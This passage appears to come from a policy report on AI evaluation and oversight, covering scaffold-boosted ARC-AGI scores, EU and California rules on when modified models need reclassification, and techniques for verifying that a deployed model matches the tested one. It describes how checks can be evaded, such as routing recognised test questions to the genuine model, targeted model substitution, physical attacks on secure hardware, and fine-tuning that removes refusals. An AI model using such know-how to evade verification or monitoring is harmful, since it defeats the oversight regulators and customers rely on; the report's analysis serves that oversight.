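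Land's system makes up to 29 separate attempts at a puzzle. It presents the grids as text in some attempts and as a picture in others, and in some it asks for a program that performs the transformation. If the first eight attempts largely agree, the system stops. Otherwise, three runs of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the attempts with their reasoning and names a first and second choice, and the two answers with the most points become the guesses. The judges can pick an answer that few attempts support. In one puzzle, 12 attempts agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another, but the judges selected the single correct one.

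| Model | Attempts out of 29 | Score alone | Cost per task alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 21 | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Preview | 7 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 37.6% | $2.40 |
| Land's system | 29 | 72.9% | $38.99 |

ARC Prize verified the 72.9% on puzzles Land had not seen and announced it in February 2026. The system scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2, the better of its two components with listed scores, at about 20 times the cost per task. Land also compares it with a 54.0% score he attributes to Gemini 3 Pro as a standalone model, but his copy of the leaderboard lists that entry as a refinement system from Poetiq, another outside developer. Outside developers had therefore built two of the three best systems on the list.

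The cost probably overstates the computation required. On a public set of similar puzzles, Land recorded 76.1% at $19.69 per task, and even there 84% of his calls to GPT-5.2 failed and had to be repeated. Both scores come from single runs, so they may be some points too high or too low by chance.

A competent imitator could get most of Land's result without copying his whole method. His system solved 128 of the 167 test grids in the public set. By his account, the judges' choices solved seven more grids than a simple majority vote would have, and an answer that a judge assembled from several flawed attempts added one more. A majority vote over the same attempts would therefore have solved about 120. Most of the gain probably came from paying for many varied attempts, which any customer could do. But when Wallace and colleagues took the most popular of several answers to biology questions,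 the score did not improve.

Land developed the main ideas on earlier models and moved them to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Preview in December 2025. An existing scaffold can raise a new model's score soon after release, before any regulator has finished reviewing the developer's own figures. However, Land expects any one scaffold's advantage to shrink as models improve, and releases after his submission had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the price.

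His result also makes it unclear which model should be credited with the 72.9%, since the system used models from three companies and none of them helped design it. If the formula for evaluated capability counts Gemini and Claude as tools in GPT-5.2's configuration, *E* for GPT-5.2 is at least 52.9% with a budget of $2 per task and at least 72.9% with $40. A rule against calling other companies' models would give a lower figure, but it would exclude a result that a customer with three accounts has already achieved.

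### How long a test result lasts

New training can make a test result outdated in a day, while better scaffolds and cheaper computation do so more slowly. If the price of computation halved every year, Land's $39 method would fit within a budget of $10 per task after two years.

None of these studies establishes a standard period for which a test result stays valid. The gain was negligible for gpt-oss in cybersecurity and 20 points for GPT-5.2 on grid puzzles, and Davidson and colleagues say that nobody knows whether the total improvement from many enhancements has a ceiling. A fixed expiry date would therefore be a guess. Repeating a test when someone retrains the model or publishes a scaffold that clearly beats the one the testers used would be more sensible, though the model's developer may learn about a new scaffold from news reports.

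How much an outdated result matters depends on who holds the weights.

| Change | Model behind an interface | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training that adds ability | The developer, or customers if it sells fine-tuning | Anyone with the skill, data and hardware |
| Training that removes refusals | The developer, or customers who get past its checks on fine-tuning | Anyone with modest skill and hardware |
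| Better scaffold or tools | Any customer, within the limits of the interface | Anyone |
| More computation per task | Any customer, up to price and usage limits | Anyone, up to the hardware they can get |

A developer that has not released a model's weights can still respond when a test result goes out of date. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor the inputs and outputs of their interfaces, and restrict features or the rate of use when someone builds a dangerous enhancement. They think this could reduce the need for a large safety margin. An interface setting can also remove part of a scaffold. ARC Prize ran Land's system through an OpenAI mode that keeps no customer data and also disables tool calls, so the attempts that normally wrote, ran and corrected a program had to write it in one go. Monitoring is less effective when a system divides its work among three companies,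 because each company sees only part of the work.

With open weights, the developer has no such second chance. Once people have copies, nobody can recall them, monitor their use or switch off a tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so the release can also make those models' safeguards fail sooner. The test before release therefore has to cover everything people may do to the model for as long as it is worth using. It needs to include fine-tuning of the kind Wallace and colleagues attempted, and to allow a wider margin than a closed model with the same score would need.

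Open-weight release also calls for an absolute threshold. OpenAI gave particular weight to how much gpt-oss would add to what other open models already offered, since it could not intervene after release. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on that comparison alone. If every developer shows that its model is only slightly better than the last one, a series of releases can reach the High level even though no single release appears to add much.

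## When must a modified model be classified again?

Further training can make a test result out of date, but it does not always lead to a new classification. Under the EU's AI Act, a model remains the same model when its provider continues to train it, and the provider must keep reassessing the risks. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, which the European Commission judges mainly by the compute used. California instead adds the compute for later training to the model's total. None of these rules reliably catches a series of small changes, especially to a model that a company uses only internally.

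### Later training by the original provider

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle, even after the model goes on sale. The Commission chose this broad definition because development is iterative. Developers merge the weights of several versions, train a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation) or store the weights with less numerical precision (quantisation), which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

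A provider could therefore spend more compute on reinforcement learning than on pre-training and still have the same model in the Commission's view. One advantage is that a provider can't shed its earlier duties by renaming an updated model. Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, its provider doesn't seem to need to notify the Commission again after each update, but it does have to keep the technical documentation up to date and continuously assess and reduce the risks, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

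Later training can still bring a model into the class. If the provider of a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP adds 2×10^24 FLOP one year after release, the total of 1.1×10^25 FLOP triggers the duty to notify.

### When a downstream modifier becomes a provider

The European Commission treats a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's model as a provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

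If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model.

Suppose a company uses 1×10^25 FLOP to modify a systemic-risk model that took 5×10^25 FLOP to train. If the company knows the original training compute, the threshold is about 1.7×10^25 FLOP, so the company does not become a provider. If it can neither find out nor estimate that figure, the threshold drops to about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, and the company becomes a provider because its modification used three times that amount.

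It is odd that the same change can have a different outcome depending on whether the modifier knows the original model's training compute. The rule makes some sense, because the replacement threshold, a third of 10^25 FLOP, is the lowest that could apply to any model that entered the class through the compute presumption. Uncertainty therefore leads to more oversight, and the modifier has a reason to ask for the figure. But the original provider may want to keep its compute secret, and the extra duties then fall on the modifier. The replacement threshold can also be too lenient. If the Commission had designated a model trained with only 6×10^24 FLOP, the true threshold would be 2×10^24 FLOP, well below the replacement.

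Compute estimates also leave room for dispute, because the Commission accepts an error margin of 30%. An estimate of 5×10^25 FLOP could mean a true figure from 3.5×10^25 to 6.5×10^25, which would put the threshold for modifications between about 1.2×10^25 and 2.2×10^25. A modification that used 1×10^25 FLOP would be below the threshold anywhere in that range, but one that used 1.5×10^25 could be above or below it.

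The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes about ten times the compute if the model has ten times as many parameters, so a fixed threshold would treat that modification as larger even though the data is the same.

A modifier that becomes a provider must prepare the documents required of every provider, but only for the modification. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The Commission's reason is that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen what such a large modification would do. It concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

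The guidelines leave a gap between the original provider's duties and the modifier's. If a different company adds the 2×10^24 FLOP to the model trained with 9×10^24, the total is still 1.1×10^25. But the modifier has used less than 3×10^24, a third of the original compute, so the criterion doesn't make it a provider. The original provider neither did the extra training nor ordered it. Nobody seems to have a duty to notify, although the Commission could still designate the model if it found out.

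### Three modifiers in a row

Suppose three unrelated companies modify the 5×10^25 FLOP model, each using 1.5×10^25 FLOP and passing its version to the next. The guidelines don't specify whether the "original model" is the first one in the chain or the one each company received. The table shows the threshold under both readings, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Company | Compute added | Total so far | Line based on the first model | Line based on the model received |
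|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| B | 1.5 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| C | 1.5 | 9.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

No company becomes a provider under either reading, although together they have added 90% of the original training compute. If the threshold rises with each modification, three companies could each add just under a third of the compute already used for the model they received, bringing the total to about 2.4 times the original, or 1.2×10^26 FLOP. The annex to the guidelines gives some support for a rising threshold, because the European Commission includes the compute behind pre-existing weights when it counts a model's total.

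Adding the modifications together would solve this problem, but it would make B the provider for a change that was half A's work, because their combined compute of 3×10^25 exceeds the threshold. B might not even know how much compute A had used. A cumulative rule would need a training record distributed with the weights, and someone would have to check that the record was accurate.

### What the one-third line leaves to judgment

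The criterion is only indicative, and the European Commission says a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. Most of the hard cases will involve modifications that use little compute. A company that fine-tunes the 5×10^25 FLOP model with 1% of its original compute uses 5×10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of what the criterion requires. Yet fine-tuning on that scale has produced large gains on some tasks and can remove a model's refusals. Removing refusals could greatly increase the systemic risk without changing the model's generality or abilities.

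The Commission could still find that such a change is significant, because the underlying test includes systemic risk. However, the guidelines give the modifier little help in predicting this, because they provide worked examples for the general-purpose model criterion but not for the modification criterion.

It can also be unclear who modified the model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface, the weights usually stay on the developer's computers. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the change. If the Commission treats the developer as the modifier, the fine-tuning is part of the original model's lifecycle and the one-third threshold doesn't apply.

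The rules for counting compute create further borderline cases. For a systemic-risk model, a company that generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. But in distillation, it need not count the compute used to train the stronger "parent" model. A modifier could therefore transfer skills from a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train while reporting only a small fraction of that compute. New tools and scaffolds also do not count toward the threshold, since adding them requires no training.

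### How American rules count fine-tuning

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by adding the compute for the original training run to the compute for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, and comparing the total with 10^26 operations. It has no separate threshold for modifications, so a developer can't avoid the limit by splitting its training into small parts. If one developer trained the 5×10^25 model and made all three later changes itself, the total would be 9.5×10^25, and a fourth change of the same size would push it over the threshold.

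The definition is less clear when several companies are involved. If a company briefly fine-tunes a model that another company trained with 2×10^26 operations, the total is above the threshold before fine-tuning begins. Read literally, the definition could make the second company the developer of a frontier model. The practical effect would be limited, because the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

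California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. With less fine-tuning, the result would have counted as a derivative of the original. A fixed threshold is easier to apply than the European one because modifiers need only their own compute figures, not another company's. But it would also have missed three successive modifiers using 1.5×10^25 operations each, even though their combined compute exceeds the threshold.

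The following table applies these rules to the earlier example of a 5×10^25 model modified with 1×10^25.

| Rule | Relevant line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU, change by the original provider | None | Same model; risk assessment continues |
| EU, change by another company that knows the original figure | 1.7×10^25 for the change | Not a provider |
| EU, change by another company that can't know or estimate it | 3.3×10^24 for the change | Becomes a provider |
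| California's SB 53 | 10^26 for the total | Total is 6×10^25; not a frontier model |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3×10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Original model is too small to be covered |

Once a model is above California's threshold, a later change can require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that each large developer must describe in its safety framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". They find a nearly identical provision in New York's RAISE Act. Both states therefore let the company define the trigger, as they do with capability thresholds.

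### Triggers for a new evaluation

The EU's Code of Practice relies less on training compute. Signatories choose the "trigger points" for their lighter evaluations and must justify their choice. The European Commission's text suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computation used to run the model) or affordances (what the model's tools and permissions allow it to do). Signatories can automate these evaluations, which need not meet the Code's full standard for elicitation.

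A deeper assessment can follow a worrying result, monitoring after release or a serious incident. That may mean repeating the full process of identifying the risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and, if not, adding safeguards and starting again. The provider can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

The Code also requires providers to update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially. According to Kwon and Casper, the Code's examples of such changes include access to additional tools and an increase in inference compute. The one-third line doesn't cover these changes. If a provider replaced a basic harness with one that preserved the model's reasoning, as in the ARC-AGI-3 tests of GPT-6 Astra, it might have to reassess the model even though the weights were the same.

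The weakness is that the provider decides what is material. Reassessment begins when the provider has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its earlier safety justification. A provider may miss such grounds if it doesn't look for them, and it has a reason not to look because reassessment takes time and money.

The Code does require a provider to review the framework itself every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if the provider has grounds to think that the framework is inadequate or that it isn't following the framework. In the review, the provider checks whether its procedures suit the models it expects to build and use over the next year. This may uncover a neglected model, but it doesn't replace testing that model.

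Company policies have also used both compute and time as triggers for reassessment. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed. Effective compute is raw compute adjusted for better training methods. The policy also called for an assessment when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Under this second condition, small changes could together trigger an assessment even if none was large enough to do so alone.

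### Comparing the model before and after

A regulator could also measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes two ways to do this. One compares broad levels of ability and the other compares individual answers.

For the first, testers rate the original and the modified model in four cognitive domains. They then add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

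*distance = the sum of |original level − modified level| over all abilities.*

If the distance is above a threshold, the regulator can treat the modified model as new. Suppose the threshold is 1 and three companies in turn each raise a different ability by 0.4. Each change is below the threshold, but the final model is 1.2 away from the original. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this measure to one that counts only the largest change, which would give 0.4 here and leave the final model below the threshold.

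When a model passes through a chain of modifiers, the measured distances of their changes add up exactly to the model's distance from the original, provided no change reverses an earlier one. If some changes do, the sum overstates that distance. A regulator could therefore add up the modifiers' own measurements and order a direct comparison with the original only when the sum became large.

The second method gives both models the same multiple-choice questions and measures how often they agree, using a statistic called CAPA. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the calculation subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy:

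*CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).*

A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected from independent models with the same scores. Suppose both models answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right 49% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer 3% of the time, so expected agreement is 52%. If the models actually agree on 64% of the questions, CAPA is 0.12/0.48, or 0.25. The modification has changed 36% of the answers even though the scores are identical. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option, which is more informative than comparing only the final choices.

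Each method can miss changes that the other detects. Two models with the same ability levels may make different mistakes, which only CAPA would show. If a modified model does much better on the hardest questions but answers the rest as before, CAPA would change little, but the ability level could rise considerably.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour ability levels because the law defines general-purpose models by their wide range of tasks. Ability levels are a reasonable way to decide whether a model is broadly new, but they are less suitable for a threshold based on one danger. Training a model to write exploits might barely alter four broad ability ratings. Comparing answers to a set of cybersecurity questions would be more sensitive, and Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this about narrow domains in general. Neither measure distinguishes improvement from decline, so a developer that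 removed dangerous knowledge could trigger the same review as one that added it. For a capability threshold, it would be simpler to repeat the original dangerous-capability tests and see whether the model now crosses the threshold. The distance measures could help decide when those tests are worth repeating.

The study leaves the choice of threshold to policymakers. It predicts that testing for a significant change would be "moderately burdensome" but gives no estimate in money or hours. The ability ratings would add less work if a provider already needed them to establish that its model was general-purpose. Both methods compare models and exclude changes such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds, so they would have to be combined with triggers like those in the Code.

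Pacchiardi and colleagues consider proxies that could reduce testing, such as the money, compute or data used for a modification. They argue that researchers should first test whether a proxy predicts changes in behaviour. For each common technique, researchers would vary the size of the modification, apply it to several models and measure the resulting distances in behaviour. A regulator could then choose the proxy value that corresponds to the distance it cares about.

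The one-third threshold is a proxy of this kind. The European Commission bases it on an "expectation" that a modification that large will significantly change the model, and its guidelines report no such experiments. One figure may not work for every technique, because training an adapter takes much less compute than full fine-tuning, and removing knowledge is easier than adding it.

### Small changes to models used inside a company

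These problems are greatest when a company uses a model without selling it. Customers want products that stay stable between releases, and a release is an obvious time to run tests. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model may have no such obvious time for testing. A company might assess it in January, then train it daily on its own code, connect it to more tools and change its workflows throughout February. By March the model might be able to do much more, although nobody had judged any single change material. Teams may also make several versions for different purposes and develop each one separately.

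Suppose a company reviews its model only when a single change raises a test score by at least two points. If the model improves by 0.3 points every working day, its score will rise by 18 points in 60 working days, or about three months, without triggering a review.

Officials would have trouble noticing changes to a model used only internally. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, large developers must send state regulators a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper object that the summaries omit the underlying test data and that regulators have no technical means of verifying them. Both laws also require developers to review their assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines that phrase. In the EU, a provider must submit a detailed model report when it places a model on the market, but for a model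 used only internally, officials mainly see the company's general safety framework.

European duties may not always apply to an internal model. A recital of the AI Act exempts a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, processes essential to a product or service for others, or uses that affect people's rights. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a back-office model that a service for customers gradually comes to depend on. The company could lose the exemption without supplying the model to anyone. The duties should apply to the most capable models whatever their use, because they are in the systemic-risk class, but a modified model may enter that class without its owner realising.

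### Cumulative counts, fixed dates and advance approval

The most direct reply is to compare each new version with the last one that was fully assessed, so that small changes add up. In the example above, a five-point limit on the total change would require a review on the 17th working day. CERRE suggests a version of this for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools. Regulators would leave routine updates alone but periodically check whether a series of them amounted to a "substantial modification", which under the Act requires a new conformity assessment. CERRE, whose members include Apple and Microsoft, warns that even this would add to the compliance burden.

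To keep a cumulative count, the company has to keep the assessed version for comparison, log later changes and maintain a separate count for every variant. Kwon and Casper suggest continuous logs of modifications, evaluations and incidents that regulators could inspect. The count works only for abilities that somebody measures. A model that improves steadily at programming could gain a dangerous cyber ability while its score on a biology test stayed the same.

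Reviewing models on fixed dates avoids arguments about which changes are material. A quarterly review would find the 18-point gain even if the company considered each day's progress trivial. But people would have been using the model for most of the quarter with abilities nobody had assessed, and a major upgrade the day after a review would go unexamined for three months. A rule could instead require a review on a fixed date or after a set amount of cumulative change, whichever came first. Rapid progress would then trigger an early review, and the scheduled reviews would still find changes the company had failed to count.

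A regulator could also approve some changes in advance. The AI Act already allows this for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider described in its first conformity assessment don't count as a substantial modification if they stay within the limits set there. This would suit a company that retrains a model every month on similar data, since it could agree on the conditions once instead of seeking approval each time.

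Advance approval depends on predicting what the training will do. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can bound how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. A company could keep a promise to use only a certain amount and kind of data, and the model could still gain an unexpected ability. Approval should therefore depend on a short test after each update as well as on what went into the training.

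An update that works as planned can still cause problems in other systems that depend on the updated one. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide when to alert ward staff. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But the ratings now mean something slightly different, so the second system may raise alerts less reliably even though it hasn't changed. A company whose internal models use one another's outputs could have the same problem, and would need to test the connected models together after changing one of them.

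## How can an outsider check that the deployed model is the tested one?

A company that trains its internal model every day is soon running weights that nobody has tested. An outsider who wants to rely on a test result has to confirm three claims, and no single method supports all three well. The testers must have run the test as they describe it, the weights now in service must be the ones they tested, and the company must not have trained another version without declaring it.

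| Method | Proper test | Same weights in service | No undeclared training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Identifies the tested weights | Yes, if the checker knows which file the server loads | No |
| Attestation by secure hardware | Yes, for the code and data loaded | Yes, on attested machines | Only on attested machines |
| Recomputing a sample | Yes, by repeating part of the test | Yes, with small error rates | Partly, by repeating logged work |
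| Statistical comparison of answers | No | Weak evidence | No |
| Cryptographic proof | Possible in principle | Yes, for each proven answer | No |
| Inspection and compute accounting | No | No | Yes, for large training runs |

### Hashing the weights

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that resists forgery, because nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. Evaluators can compute the hash of the model's weights file before a test and publish it with the score. An inspector can later compute the hash of the file on the company's server and compare the two. Hashing a one-terabyte file takes a little over three minutes on a computer that reads five gigabytes a second. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so even a company that keeps them secret can publish it.

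Comparing the hashes of the tested and deployed files only works if the inspector knows which file the server is running. A company could hand over the tested file and serve customers from another. Even an honest company may fail the check, because many providers store the weights with less precision to save memory, which changes the hash but barely changes the answers. A rule based on hashes would therefore need a register of approved versions, and it would also have to cover any adapters that run alongside the original file.

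### Attestation by secure hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that the operating system and the company running the machine cannot normally read or alter it. *Attestation* is signed evidence from that hardware about what it is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware measures the software at launch and signs the measurement with a key traceable to the manufacturer. NVIDIA's version extends the protection to its AI chips, which release the keys for a session only after the signatures are verified.

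The measured software must also hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in its report, so that the report can be tied to a tested model. The checker then needs the report, the manufacturer's public key and a list of approved hashes, but not the weights or any user's prompts. The checker also has to trust the serving software. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the software's components would have to be open source.

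Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for a model with 8 billion parameters on one NVIDIA H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by about 3% and the wait for the first token rose by 16%. With a single request, throughput fell by 15%. The figures might differ for a large model spread over many chips.

The same hardware can show that a test took place as described. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the auditor and the developer load the model, the test code and the questions into a trusted execution environment, run the test there, and publish the signed results in a public registry. This keeps the questions hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the auditor. A user can later check that the model answering them is the one in the registry. The prototype used Llama-3.1. The signature shows which test ran on which model, but a signed score can still be too low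 if the test elicited the model's capabilities poorly.

The main weakness is physical access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a device between a computer's memory modules and their slots and extracts secrets from the protected area. It notes that such attacks are harder in guarded data centres. Guards help protect a customer against thieves, but here the party under inspection may own the data centre and employ the guards. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the threat model of NVIDIA's system does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its connections.

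### Recomputing a sample of answers

A checker who has the tested model's weights can run them on the same prompt as the deployed model and compare the answers. Requiring an exact match is too strict, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the chip and on how many requests they process at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, even with random sampling switched off.

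The method allows for small differences between the provider's output and the checker's. A language model scores each possible next token, and the serving software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the checker start from the same random seed, they add the same noise, and over 98% of their tokens match. Where the tokens differ, the checker measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the total for its own. If the checker's token has a total of 12.4, a provider's token with 12.3 could be the result of rounding, but one with 8 would be suspicious. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold taken from honest runs on trusted machines.

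With 300 tokens of output, Karvonen and colleagues could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. Smaller changes were harder to detect. For one model, the effect of raising the temperature setting from 1.0 to 1.1 was difficult to tell apart from the normal variation between two types of NVIDIA chip.

The checker can process a finished answer in one pass, often at three to five times the throughput of generating it. Rechecking 1% of a provider's traffic would therefore take roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of the computation used to generate all of it. Disclosure is the bigger obstacle, since the checker needs the weights, the full prompt including any hidden instructions, and the seed. A company might give these to a regulator or a secure facility, but an ordinary customer would not get them unless the model has open weights.

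A variant that uses short fingerprints of the model's internal activity can detect the 4-bit copy from two tokens and needs no shared seed. However, it shows only that the model processed the text. A provider could write any text it liked, run the genuine model over it and submit a perfect fingerprint.

### Comparing answers from an interface

An outsider can send prompts and study the replies without the provider's cooperation. Asking the model for its name is nearly useless. Cai and colleagues found that the replies give at most the model family and developer, and that a hidden instruction can often make them misidentify the model. Trained text classifiers distinguished original models from compressed copies with accuracy close to 50%, about the same as guessing. A more general statistical test did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed copy.

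Later tests use a local copy of the authentic model as a reference. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, check where the provider's answers rank among answers from the local copy. They report that this detects compressed, fine-tuned and substituted models better than earlier methods. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how improbable each answer is under the claimed model. It first adjusts for shifts that affect all the answers, such as those caused by a different temperature, and then counts the answers that remain very improbable.

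The company tried this with 200 requests per audit and had a substitute model answer a known share of them. The table gives the chance of detection for some combinations.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Settings | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short answers | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | Short answers | 9% | 33% | 73% |
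| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | Ordinary use | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | Ordinary use | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Ordinary use | 95% | 100% | 100% |

An audit costs less than 16 cents in interface charges and takes up to eight minutes on one AI chip. Across 26 services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. At that rate, an honest provider audited monthly would more likely than not have at least one false alarm in a year. The audit barely detected an older release of the same model (fourth row) at a substitution rate that exposed every other substitute in the table. A developer that updates its own model without announcing it presents much the same problem.

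*API-TAIL* deliberately treats some changes as legitimate, including a default system prompt and moderate compression of the weights. That suits customers checking whether they are getting the model they paid for, but a regulator might care about those changes.

For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, only someone with the weights can run these newer tests. Evaluators could instead save a large set of answers during the official test and compare them with later answers from the public interface. This doesn't require the weights, but it relies on the older kind of test, which failed under 20% mixing.

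### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a provider sends a fraction *f* of requests to another model, and a checker examines *n* requests at random. If every check is decisive, the chance of finding at least one substitution is

*P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.*

With *f* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance that every check misses is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so *P* is about 95%. For the same confidence, a checker needs 29 checks if *f* is 10%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* is about 3/*f*. The total number of requests hardly matters, so 300 checks give about the same confidence for a service with a billion requests as for one with a million.

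In practice, a single check is rarely decisive. If 1% of answers come from a substitute model and each check recognises a substitute only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one, and reaching 95% takes about 600. False alarms are a bigger problem. If a check wrongly flags 1% of genuine answers, an honest provider has a 95% chance of at least one flag in 300 checks, so a single flag is not good evidence of cheating. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, that chance drops to 3%. *API-TAIL* reaches a verdict only on a whole batch, so these calculations do not apply to its 200 requests.

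The formula also holds only if the provider cannot tell which requests are checks. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise familiar test questions and send only those to the genuine model. A better procedure is for the provider to log every request and answer, and publish a hash of the log before the auditor chooses the sample. The provider then cannot change its answers to suit the sample. The auditor still needs evidence that the log is complete, such as billing records or test requests that should appear in it.

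A company could also send only one customer's requests to an untested model. Its overall *f* could then be tiny, and the harm might come from a single conversation. Random sampling is therefore better at catching a provider that substitutes models on many requests to save money than one that hides a few dangerous substitutions.

### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a provider show that a particular set of weights produced an answer, without disclosing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, much like a hash. When it answers a prompt, it turns the model's calculations into a large set of equations and produces a proof that all of them hold. The checker verifies the proof against the commitment, usually with far less work than running the model.

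These proofs used to be very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method commits to the intermediate results in a few milliseconds and then discloses only the values along a path through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds, but it exposes some of the weights to the checker and covers only a small part of the computation.

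*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports much better figures for a complete proof. One graphics processor took 92.5 seconds to prove the computation of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on a 4,096-token sequence. The proof costs 6.4 cents at public prices, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, so proving every answer is impractical. An auditor who needs proofs for only the 300 decisive checks in the earlier example would pay about $19.

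Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. Its proofs also apply only to a version of the model that does all its calculations in whole numbers. That version's top-ranked next token matches the ordinary model's at 86.3% of positions. A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to all customers, and evaluators would have to test that version.

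Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token of an answer, whereas Sable covers every token, the random choices and where the answer stops.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the whole-number version. The provider runs its normal software, records the intermediate results, and later proves that randomly chosen parts are correct within rounding error. The proof would also cover hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. Song uses the same sampling formula but needs many more samples, because the provider generates the proof itself and could retry until the samples missed the bad parts. If half the computation were wrong, five samples would find an error 97% of the time in a single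 attempt. To allow for up to 2^64 attempts, Song requires 315 samples in three groups.

At this default setting, a provider could still skip just under half the computation or replace just under half the tokens without detection. Lowering the tolerance to 10% requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work. The preprint is by one independent researcher, and one of its reported proofs took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so this is an early result.

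### Changed scaffolds and filters

A company can pass every check on the weights and still offer a system very different from the one tested. GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the same weight hash. If an operator switches off a filter that runs as separate software, the hash stays the same and recomputed answers still match.

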